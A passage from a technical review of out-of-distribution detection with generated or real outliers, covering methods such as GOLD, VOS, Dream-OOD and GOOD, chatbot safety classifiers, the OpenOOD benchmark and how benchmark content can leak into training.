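Gholami and colleagues also tested GOLD without the selected examples and without its special loss, which adds a term to cross-entropy to limit the effect of wrong labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written texts only | 55.4 | 90.6 | 67.1 | 20.0 |
| With selected examples | 59.5 | 91.4 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
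| With special loss | 59.1 | 91.0 | 63.1 | 17.3 |
| With both (GOLD) | 62.5 | 91.7 | 69.6 | 25.3 |

Adding selected examples to the prompt improves every score by 0.7 to 8.0 points. This supports using feedback, but it doesn't show that energy is a good way to choose the examples, because any three unusual texts in the prompt might make the next batch more varied. The missing control would pick texts from step 3 at random and leave everything else the same.

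More data helped mainly on SVAMP, the task unfamiliar to T5. When the number of generated texts increased from 1,000 to 5,000, accuracy on SVAMP rose from 17.3% to 28.3%, but it fell from 91.5% to 89.4% on QNLI and stayed at 69.3% on RTE. For tasks that T5 can already do, a small number of examples may do little more than get it to use the right format.

GOLD still produces some wrong labels. Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4 check them, and it agreed with 80.3% of GOLD's labels for QNLI and 72.1% for RTE. In one published RTE example, the first sentence states that digital technology has the potential to improve farming. The second states that it will lead to more food and better nutrition, which does not follow, but LLaMA2-7B labelled the pair as entailment. GPT-4 agreed with fewer of Prompt2Model's labels, 38.6% for QNLI and 59% for RTE, so making the writing more random can lead to more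 wrong labels.

### Detectors trained on written outliers

Language models can also write outliers for a detector to reject. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, use Llama 3 70B for this. For near-OOD texts, they put ID examples in the prompt. For far-OOD texts, they first have the model write a few examples, then put those in a second prompt. They remove repetitive or badly formed texts, then train a classifier based on Llama-2 13B with an extra class for outliers.

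They tested this on two kinds of ID data. Civil Comments contains comments from news websites, which the classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. BeaverTails contains questions and answers, which the classifier sorts into harmful and acceptable. The OOD sets include school maths problems (GSM8K) and Python programming problems (MBPP). The table shows FPR95 in per cent, and its last column is for a classifier trained on real outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers.

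| ID data | OOD test set | Softmax | Energy | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K | 100.00 | 96.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Civil Comments | MBPP | 100.00 | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.31 | 70.35 | 10.16 | 0.06 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 92.77 | 84.89 | 12.66 | 4.79 |
| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 91.35 | 47.38 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
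| BeaverTails | MBPP | 98.60 | 34.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71 | 92.50 | 55.78 | 22.00 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.36 | 92.94 | 66.38 | 50.56 |

The written outliers give much better results than softmax or energy on every test. They also beat ReAct and DICE (which ignores a trained network's less important weights) on every test. Maths and programming problems become trivial to detect, but the detector still accepts more than half of the OOD texts in the last two rows. In the row with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the known classes also drops from 83.54% to 68.91%.

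Part of the weakness of the energy score may come from having only two classes. If the two logits always averaged zero, they would be a and −a, and energy would rank texts in the same order as the top softmax probability. With two classes, energy can therefore do better than that probability only if the average logit varies between texts in a useful way.

The comparison also favours the written outliers because Abbas and colleagues train a separate detector for each test set, on texts written to stand in for that kind of outlier. The softmax and energy scores do not use this information. Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to other outliers, since a detector trained on written substitutes for ToxiGen and GSM8K rejected all the MBPP programming problems at the usual threshold. But programming problems are easy to tell from news comments, so this result does not show how well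 the method handles unexpected near-OOD texts.

ToxiGen is a questionable OOD set for a toxicity classifier because its statements fall into the classifier's two classes, toxic and harmless. They are also machine-generated, while people wrote the comments in Civil Comments. A detector trained on text from Llama 3 might reject ToxiGen partly because the text is machine-written. Machine writing cannot explain the results on film reviews or maths problems, which people wrote.

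Two further experiments suggest that the data matter more than the design of the detector. With film reviews as the OOD set, replacing the extra class with a separate binary detector lowered FPR95 from 10.16% to 8.13% and raised accuracy on the known classes from 89.95% to 92.04%. Abbas and colleagues also added a small detector to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. The detector had to tell ordinary chat from maths and programming, where the reward model is unreliable. Its accuracy was 94.80% when trained on outliers written by a language model and 95.20% when trained on real ones.

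### Energy in the loss but not in the writing

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, combine written outliers with an energy-margin loss. Their ID data are mostly scientific papers linked by citations, and the classifier sorts each paper by topic. GPT-4o-mini writes titles and abstracts for papers on other topics, but the energies do not affect what it writes. (The paper defines its OOD score with the wrong sign for this loss, which is probably a slip in the write-up.)

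On a set of diabetes papers called PubMed, training with ten abstracts written by a language model raised AUROC from 59.54% to 79.08%, compared with 88.52% for training on real outliers. The ten abstracts closely match the test because the prompt includes the topic that the classifier has to reject. Developers of a deployed system would rarely know that topic in advance.

Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out OOD papers from 200 unlabelled ones, giving it only the names of the known topics. Training on the papers it picked gave an AUROC of 89.85%, slightly better than training on the known real outliers. Its judgements were only 84.10% accurate on the PubMed test set, but the papers it picked were real ones from the same collection.

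### Boundary cases for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers check messages to a chatbot and block harmful requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds OOD detection to such a classifier so that it can flag requests unlike those in its training data. The classifier is based on GPT-2, a small language model, and has two classes, safe and unsafe.

Yang and colleagues train the classifier on 19,138 ordinary requests and 17,176 outliers from an existing collection of prompts designed to get round safety rules. They combine cross-entropy on the ordinary requests with the two energy margins of Liu and colleagues, giving each part equal weight. Yang and colleagues call the energy a "confidence score", although a higher value means that the classifier is less confident.

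The finished detector uses Mahalanobis distance instead of energy. It measures the distance from a request's features to the average features of safe requests and to those of unsafe requests, and flags the request if both distances are large. In a test with 1,050 outliers and 954 ordinary requests, the detector caught 95.5% of the outliers, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were outliers. Energy gave a lower F1 score at all three thresholds tested, even though the training had acted directly on energy.

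One possible reason is that energy depends only on two logits, so it can miss unusual features that distance detects. Yang and colleagues compare the scores on the same trained classifier, which does not show how much the energy loss improved the distance score.

A safety classifier should catch harmful requests without blocking harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each narrow type of harmful request, a language model writes boundary cases on the harmless side of the boundary, which are harmless requests on the same topic that use much of the same vocabulary. For example, a question about how investigators identify arson shares many words with a request for help committing it.

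These pairs make individual words less useful as shortcuts. If a word appears in nine harmful requests for every harmless one, a classifier that uses only that word should give a 90% probability that the request is harmful. If the word is equally common in both groups, the classifier has to use the rest of the text. Selecting only hard outliers, as POEM does, can make a detector too strict near the boundary. Adding harmless examples there counteracts this.

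Almost half of HaloGuard's 1.26 million training and test texts are harmless requests close to a harmful topic. Another 17% are ordinary requests on subjects such as cooking or programming, because a classifier can also block everyday messages over irrelevant features such as an unusual format. The developers keep each pair, along with its translations and reworded versions, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that the classifier isn't tested on variants of texts it was trained on.

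HaloGuard's developers define boundary cases in advance with a written policy of 2,940 subcategories, rather than finding them with an energy score. The examples therefore do not depend on one classifier's weaknesses, but some may be easy for that classifier. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly blocks 4.3% of harmless requests and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. Its average F1 score of 90.9% is the highest of the open models the developers compared, including some more than 30 times its size. The developers ran these tests themselves, and they modeled the style of their own texts on the published training portions of several of the same benchmarks.

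## Whether generated outliers help under a common test

Most of the results so far come from the teams that proposed the methods, and each team chose its own network, test images and score. Even the same method can have very different results in two papers. For VOS on ImageNet-100, Karzanov and Detyniecki report an average FPR95 about 20 points lower than the figure Sun and Liu list, a larger difference than most of those between competing methods.

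### Why figures from separate papers cannot be ranked

Zhang and colleagues charted the ID and OOD datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Several papers used OOD images with known flaws, and some researchers, including Liang and colleagues, tuned their detectors on the test images. The definition of FPR95 also varies, since Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class and most papers on generated outliers do not.

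In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) use features from the backgrounds of ID photographs as outliers. They train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, while Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD use the smaller ResNet-34. Their CIFAR tests include six OOD sets instead of five, and they fine-tune the CIFAR networks for 30 extra passes through the data. They also apply ReAct before computing the energy. Any of these choices could move the average by several points.

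Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried several scores on the same trained networks in *BootOOD* and found that changing the score alone can completely change a result. BootOOD makes virtual outliers by mixing the feature vectors of two images from different classes. If the vectors have equal length and are almost at right angles, an equal mixture has about 71% of their length. Training pushes the outliers towards even shorter lengths, so that vector length can help separate ID from OOD. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in per cent.

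| Score on the BootOOD network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.65 | 81.98 | 80.79 |
| Top softmax probability | 89.17 | 82.31 | 84.16 |
| Entropy | 88.32 | 83.09 | 82.95 |
| Length of the feature vector | 92.40 | 43.09 | 74.75 |

Feature length is the best score on CIFAR-10 but worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 43.09%, although training targeted feature length on both datasets. The paper plots feature lengths on CIFAR-100 and describes only a narrow overlap between ID and OOD images, which is hard to reconcile with that AUROC. BootOOD's main results use the best score for each dataset. Wang and colleagues say they chose each score using only ID validation images, but ID images alone are not enough to measure how well a score separates them from outliers.

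### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 fixes most of these choices in advance. For the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and repeat each experiment three times. If a method has its own training recipe, they use it. For ImageNet-1K, they mostly use networks that others have trained.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Real training outliers |
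|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

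Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes in a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes.

Researchers may tune a detector only on separate validation images. The validation and training outliers must come from classes that do not appear among the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule for training outliers, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

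Zhang and colleagues also examined how many of the errors come from bad test images. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the energy score has an AUROC of 83.97% on the full Places set but 90.06% on 153 Places images that other researchers had checked. Many of the remaining images probably show a known class, so accepting them is wrongly counted as an error. The same check changes AUROC on iNaturalist by only 0.09 points. OpenOOD's ImageNet tests leave out Places, while the papers on Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD all include it. But those papers use ID data with only 100 classes, so fewer Places images should overlap with those classes.

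### Results on near-OOD and far-OOD images

The table gives AUROC in per cent for two detectors without outliers, one with virtual outliers and one with real outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy, no outliers | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
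| VOS | 87.70 | 90.83 | 80.93 | 81.32 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

VOS has almost the same near-OOD results as plain energy. The differences are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 points, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviation across runs is about half a point. On far-OOD images VOS gains 1.55 points on CIFAR-100 and changes little elsewhere. Both detectors use the energy score, so these differences come from training.

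NPOS has a near-OOD AUROC of 89.78% on CIFAR-10, two points better than energy, but it is about three points worse than energy on CIFAR-100 (78.35%) and ImageNet-200 (79.40%). Its best result is 94.49% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, compared with 90.86% for energy on an ordinary classifier. Part of that lead probably comes from the score. NPOS trains a network without a final classification layer, so its detector has to use features instead of logits. On an ordinary classifier, the distance to the nearest stored features already reaches 93.16% on the same images.

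Outlier exposure with real images helps more on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, at least for small photographs. On near-OOD images, it beats the softmax score by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200. On far-OOD images, it gains 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100 but loses 1.1 on ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets.

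Training on real outliers does not always improve detection. Zhang and colleagues tested three other methods on CIFAR-100 with the same training outliers and got near-OOD AUROCs of 77.07%, 78.02% and 80.95%. The best is only 0.04 points above plain energy, which uses no outliers.

OpenOOD has no ImageNet-1K results for training with generated or real outliers, because Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run VOS or NPOS and had no clean set of real outliers. Among scores for an already trained classifier, the best on ImageNet-1K is ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. It reaches 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD ones, compared with 75.89% and 89.47% for energy. Training on altered versions of the ID photographs with AugMix raises ASH's near-OOD result to 82.16%. The images AugMix adds all show known classes, so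 a study that credits its gain to generated outliers should also show that ordinary data augmentation would not have done as well. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH reaches only 75.27% on near-OOD images, far below the softmax baseline.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides a public leaderboard and test code, so later researchers can add comparable results. SONA, which edits the object in a real photograph, provides the strongest evidence that generated images can help on near-OOD tests. The baselines in its ImageNet-200 table match OpenOOD's to two decimal places, and its near-OOD AUROC of 88.38% is well above those of both plain energy and real outliers. However, SONA does not use an energy gradient to generate its images.

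BootOOD's gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues trained OpenOOD's pretrained networks further and compared their results with OpenOOD's on near-OOD images. With the softmax score, BootOOD gains 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet-200. With the energy score, it gains 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100 but loses 1.7 on ImageNet-200. Its best result on CIFAR-100, 83.09%, is five points below OpenOOD's figure for outlier exposure, although Wang and colleagues claim to beat that method there.

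Work on real outliers has also continued. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give outliers equal class probabilities. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards useful information, because a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. They divide the classifier's logits by a learned temperature and use the resulting probabilities as the target. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 3 lowers the truck's probability from 94% to 61%, so the target is less confident but still favours the truck. Compared with outlier exposure, AOE lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 0.64% for near-OOD images and 9.11% for far-OOD ones, and on ImageNet-200 by about 2% for both.

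VOS had looked strongest in object detection, but it does poorly in a test on street scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) compares VOS with a detector trained on the same ID images without outliers, and counts everything that detector finds as an unknown object, whatever class it predicts. This crude rule beats VOS on all three benchmarks, although on one it produces five times as many false alarms. VOS finds very few of the unknown objects. The paper's own method, which trains a detector to find synthetic outliers in images, also beats VOS on all three.

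Few near-OOD results exist for training images generated by diffusion models. Liao and colleagues report that BOOD beats Dream-OOD on near-OOD images with ImageNet-100 as the ID data. GOOD's four ImageNet-100 test sets contain plants, scenes and textures, so they provide little evidence about near-OOD objects. Karzanov and Detyniecki make the same criticism of the usual CIFAR tests, and they describe their GCOS as "competitive rather than dominant" on far-OOD images. On Places365, for example, plain energy and VOS do slightly better than GCOS.

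### Controls for energy guidance

A fair test of energy guidance would compare it with a control that differs only in having the gradient switched off. Both would use the same generator, prompts, number of images, number of fine-tuning steps and test-time score. A second control would get the same extra training on ID images alone. Suppose FPR95 were 49% for the original classifier, 46% after extra ID training, 35% after training on unguided images and 31% after training on guided ones. Training on guided images would then have lowered FPR95 by 18 points, but only four of those points would be due to the energy gradient.

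Some image-generation studies include a version of the unguided control, but none tests an energy gradient. The ablations for Dream-OOD, BOOD and SONA each replace or remove one step in making the images, and their results support including that step, while GOOD has no such control.

In GOOD, training on the energy-guided images alone gives almost the same FPR95 as training on the distance-guided images alone. If the energy gradient were especially useful, the gap would probably be larger. Both gradients may find good outliers, or most of the gain may come from what the two sets share, such as the generator, the prompts and the additional training.

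The number of images is easier to match. Dream-OOD and BOOD use the same number, so comparing them is fair in this respect. GOOD uses less than a quarter as many, which puts it at a disadvantage if more images help.

Several studies keep the test-time score constant. OpenOOD does so when comparing energy with VOS, and GOOD's ablation includes a version with the ordinary energy score. BootOOD's table of scores can serve the same purpose if each row is compared with OpenOOD's result for the same score.

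The least common control is to give the compared methods equal training. Wang and colleagues come close with a version of BootOOD that keeps the extra training but drops the loss on feature length. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 4.2% lower than the full method's, so extra training alone does not explain BootOOD's gain. They also removed the initial period of ordinary ID training, which lowered AUROC by 2.6%. The amount and timing of ordinary training can therefore change AUROC by as much as many published improvements do. The street-scene study uses a simpler control, a detector trained on the same ID images as VOS, and this detector outperforms VOS.

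### Costs in accuracy and computing time

Most training methods in OpenOOD lower classification accuracy by less than a percentage point. VOS lowers it by 0.75 points on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and 0.14 on ImageNet-200, while outlier exposure lowers it by between 0.4 and 0.6 on each. But UDG, which groups unlabelled outside images into clusters during training, lowers accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.37% to 68.11%.

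A small loss in accuracy can outweigh better detection when OOD inputs are rare. GOOD's accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 0.48 points below the original classifier's, but it lowers FPR95 by 17.86 points with the ordinary energy score. On 1,000 inputs that include one outlier, the fine-tuned classifier would mislabel about five more ID images and catch 0.18 more outliers on average. If both errors are equally serious, GOOD is worthwhile only when more than about 2.6% of inputs are OOD. When a missed outlier is far more serious than a wrong label, as it may be in medical diagnosis, GOOD is worthwhile at much lower OOD rates.

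The methods differ more in computing time than in accuracy. Dream-OOD took 10 hours to generate images for 100 classes, so it would need about 100 hours for ImageNet-1K on the same hardware. GOOD's guided sampling is slower and would take about 130 hours. VOS doesn't need this time because it makes no images. After training, Dream-OOD and BOOD need only one pass through the network and a small calculation for each input.

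Test-time scores also take time and memory. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 images and found that some, including nearest-neighbour distance and ASH, take orders of magnitude longer than the simplest scores. Nearest-neighbour methods must also store the features of the training images. GOOD's combined score uses nearest-neighbour distance, so its best result requires this extra time and storage as well as the computation to generate images.

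### Large pre-trained models

Researchers can now start from networks trained on far more data than any of the ID datasets contains. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Lu and colleagues put detectors based on such models in a separate category, partly because the meaning of "out-of-distribution" is changing for networks trained on so much data.

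Zhang and colleagues compared both models with a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K, using networks of the same general design. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images without synthetic outliers, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on its features, was better on both, also without synthetic outliers.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer detector that uses CLIP to compare images with texts describing things outside the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the detector has an AUROC of 99.97% on handwritten digits and 84.19% on CIFAR-10 images. The paper also lists OpenOOD's results for VOS, which are 80.93% on near-OOD images and 81.32% on far-OOD ones. But VOS used a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 small photographs, so we can't tell from these results which detection method is better. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data,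 the CLIP detector reaches 91.81% on CIFAR-100 images. Outlier exposure averages 94.82% over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with the much smaller ResNet-18, so good real outliers are still valuable even when pre-trained models are available.

Pre-training probably narrows the advantage of synthetic outliers on far-OOD images, because it leaves less room for improvement. There is still plenty of room on near-OOD images. For example, the CLIP detector's FPR95 on NINCO is 60.90% with ImageNet-1K as the ID data.

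The comparison with ordinary classifiers also leaves out some of the data behind generated images. Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD train small classifiers, but their outliers come from Stable Diffusion, which learned from billions of captioned images. A CLIP detector uses that kind of knowledge without generating images. To find out whether the generated images add anything, researchers would have to fine-tune the same pre-trained network with and without them and test both versions on near-OOD images.

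## How benchmark content can leak into generated outliers

Stable Diffusion's training images come from the web, and so do the photographs in most OOD benchmarks. A generated outlier may therefore resemble a test outlier because the generator learned from that photograph, or from thousands of others of the same object. Training a detector on such outliers could lower its FPR95 on the benchmark without helping it detect new kinds of input. Benchmark leakage includes any information about the test outliers that reaches training, tuning or scoring, whether or not images are copied.

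### Five routes

Benchmark content leaks most directly when the training outliers share classes or images with the test outliers. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on papers that GPT-4o-mini had picked from the same collection as the test papers, so the topics almost certainly overlapped. A generator can produce the same overlap. If someone prompts it for greenfinches and then tests the bird-feeder classifier on greenfinches, the result only measures performance on a kind of outlier the classifier trained on.

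A pre-trained generator can also bring in benchmark content from its own training data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* describes Dream-OOD as "provided with only ID data and classes", which is accurate for what the researchers supply, but its generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, had already been trained on parts of LAION-5B, a web collection of captioned images. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, and found copies or near-copies of 4.64% of the ImageNet test images and 10.67% of the OpenImages test images. OpenImage-O, one of OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, takes its 17,632 images from the OpenImages test set. If the same rate holds for them, about 1,900 would have copies or near-copies in LAION-400M.

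Gao and colleagues acknowledge that GOOD relies on what the diffusion model has learned, but they see this as a limit on the variety of its outliers, not as a possible leak. The same problem arises with language models, since GOLD's student model had already been trained on most of the tasks used to test it.

Prompts and class lists can reflect knowledge of the test sets. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to propose names of outlier classes, with separate prompts for far-OOD, near-OOD and fine-grained tests. The far-OOD prompt starts from the broad categories that contain the known classes, and the near-OOD prompt starts from a single class, such as "horse". Choosing a prompt requires knowing which kind of outlier to expect, and someone using a classifier at a bird feeder wouldn't know that. The choice still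 reveals much less about the test set than naming its topic in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues did.

Tuning on the test outliers leaks information even if the training data are clean. Suppose a researcher tries 25 settings that all have a true FPR95 of 40%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of the 25 measurements will be about 38% on average, and this apparent gain would disappear on a new test set. Zhang and colleagues call leaks of test information "pervasive" in OOD research. Generators add more settings to tune, such as noise level or guidance strength.

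Finally, a score can use test-set statistics after training. For example, the weight in GOOD's combined score is computed from the distances of all the test images.

### Outlier exposure and feature-space overlap

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that outlier exposure owes much of its success on standard benchmarks to training outliers that resemble the test outliers. (They are a different team from the one behind BootOOD.)

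One study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version on the usual six OOD sets, averaging the results over five runs. With the energy score, AUROC was 94.53% after ordinary training and 95.18% after ARPL+CS, an open-set method that learns reference points far from every known class. Outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised it to 98.57%.

The gain was smaller when the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset or from similar ones. Over four such tests, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 90.34% to 92.84%, but on the test that split Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown classes, it lowered AUROC from 81.28% to 80.16%.

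The larger experiments used a ResNet-50 and the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which sorts unknown classes into easy and hard by their similarity to the known classes. The training outliers came from Places or from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the largest logit as the score.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
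|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Easy | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet-1K | Hard | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Bird species | Easy | 88.29 | 79.16 | 75.19 |
| Bird species | Hard | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| Car models | Easy | 94.03 | 91.02 | 84.03 |
| Car models | Hard | 82.24 | 78.69 | 71.34 |
| Aircraft | Easy | 90.65 | 88.38 | 74.20 |
| Aircraft | Hard | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |

Outlier exposure now reduces performance in most rows. Wang and colleagues also include two sets of corrupted or restyled ImageNet images. They report overall averages of 82.71% without outliers, 78.88% with Places and 71.51% with YFCC15M. The ten individual results for Places and YFCC15M average 79.06% and 73.97%, so the losses are somewhat smaller than printed, but the order is the same.

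Places still helps on ImageNet-1K, where it raises the energy score's AUROC from 79.76% to 83.47% on the easy classes and from 74.96% to 75.61% on the hard ones. The bird results are much worse, perhaps because a network learns little about unfamiliar birds from pictures of scenes.

To measure the resemblance between two sets of outliers, Wang and colleagues scale all feature vectors to length one and compute

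D = average of d(z_test, z_train)

over every test outlier and its K nearest training outliers. Suppose K is 2 and there are two test images. If one has neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and the other at 0.7 and 0.9, D is 0.5. They also use a second measure, which compares the two sets as whole distributions. By both measures, and in both the small and the large experiments, AUROC falls as the distance between training and test outliers grows.

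Two further checks support this. When Wang and colleagues searched the CIFAR-10 images and the training outliers together, the nearest neighbours of texture and scene images from the test sets were training outliers. This did not happen consistently in the large experiments. They also replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and detection got worse. The second check is more convincing because the known classes and test sets stayed the same.

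The nearest-neighbour search is weaker evidence because its features came from networks that had trained on outliers. Outlier exposure pushes all outliers towards the same output, so any test image that the detector rejects may end up near the training outliers in feature space, even if it looks nothing like them. Some of the closeness could therefore result from good detection.

The drop at larger scale has another possible cause. Fifteen million Flickr photographs must include many ordinary pictures of birds, cars and aircraft. Training on those pictures as outliers makes a classifier less confident about its known classes, which could lower AUROC regardless of how close the photographs are to the test outliers.

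The study gives good reason to expect worse results on outliers that don't resemble the training ones. But it measures resemblance and doesn't count shared images or classes, so it doesn't show that test content leaked into training.

### Variety or copying?

A defender of outlier exposure could reply that training outliers are supposed to resemble test outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) describe the method's training outliers as a "proxy for the distribution of natural images". If a camera will capture natural images, a good sample of them should resemble what it captures. The paper's theory also implies that training on outliers is ideal when the test outliers come from the same distribution.

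*MMATR-X* (2026), a paper on satellite and radar images, counts training data as contaminated if it contains test images, their labels or near-duplicates, but not if it only shares a sensor type, region or resolution with the test data. Its audit found 160 training images that were also in one test set. Removing them from the test set lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points.

Shared classes are harder to judge. Training on photographs of greenfinches is sensible if greenfinches visit the garden, but a good result on other greenfinches is little evidence of how the detector will handle squirrels. Shared classes therefore count as leakage if the claim is about unknown kinds of input. Copied test images, and tuning or scoring on test data, count as leakage whatever the claim. A shared domain, such as photographs in general, is legitimate if the researchers would have made the same outliers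 for a benchmark with different classes.

An average over all test outliers may not show whether a detector improved because the generated outliers were varied or because they copied test outliers. Suppose a detector accepts 40% of all test outliers as in-distribution before training on generated ones. If a fifth of the test outliers overlap with the generated ones, and the detector improves only on that fifth, the 40% average still falls.

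| Test outliers | Share of test set | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| New kinds | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 33% |

The average falls by seven points, about twice BOOD's lead over Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100, even though detection of new kinds of input has not improved.

GOOD's images lowered FPR95 from 48.68% to 30.82% with the ordinary energy score. By the same arithmetic, overlapping test images could explain all of that gain only if they made up at least 37% of the test outliers, even if the FPR on them fell to zero. Ramos and colleagues found far lower rates of overlap in LAION-400M, though they did not check GOOD's four test sets. GOOD's prompts also name only known classes. Copied test images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, and the lack of a control with unguided images is a more serious problem.

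### Copies across visual datasets

Ramos and colleagues compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP features. They counted pairs at 0.98 or above as identical and pairs from 0.95 to 0.98 as near-identical. These strict thresholds produced almost no false matches. However, when the researchers tested flipped, cropped or recoloured images, only 16% met the 0.95 threshold. The true overlap is therefore probably higher than the reported rates.

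They then tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. It correctly classified 67.65% of the ImageNet validation images that had near-identical copies in its training data, compared with 54.84% of a random sample of the same size. Excluding the images with copies lowered accuracy on the benchmark only slightly, from 54.18% to 53.54%. Photographs that appear in many places on the web may also be easier to classify.

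Duplicates within ImageNet give better evidence of memorisation. Ramos and colleagues found 778 validation images that also appear in the training set under a different label. A ResNet-50 classified only 29.18% of them correctly, compared with 80.37% of all validation images. The network had probably memorised the training labels, since accuracy should have been higher if these images were merely easy.

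Other recent audits found anything from almost no overlap to complete overlap. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 images (71.9%) in a Vietnamese captioning test set had near-duplicates in the training data. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) started with 1,195 suspicious pairs and confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports that one public collection of grape leaf images contains all of another, which partly explains why classifiers trained on one did almost perfectly on the other.

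### Known classes inside OOD test sets

Test sets can also have the reverse fault, where an image that counts as OOD shows a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?*. They counted an image as OOD only if no object from any known class was visible, even in the background, which is stricter than the label-based definition.

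| OOD test set | Images with a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB, easy | 53.4 |
| SSB, hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 |

Some of these errors come from the choice of classes. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class called "hay". Others come from single images, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Huang and Li had selected this Places set by hand to avoid such overlap, so checking class names is not enough.

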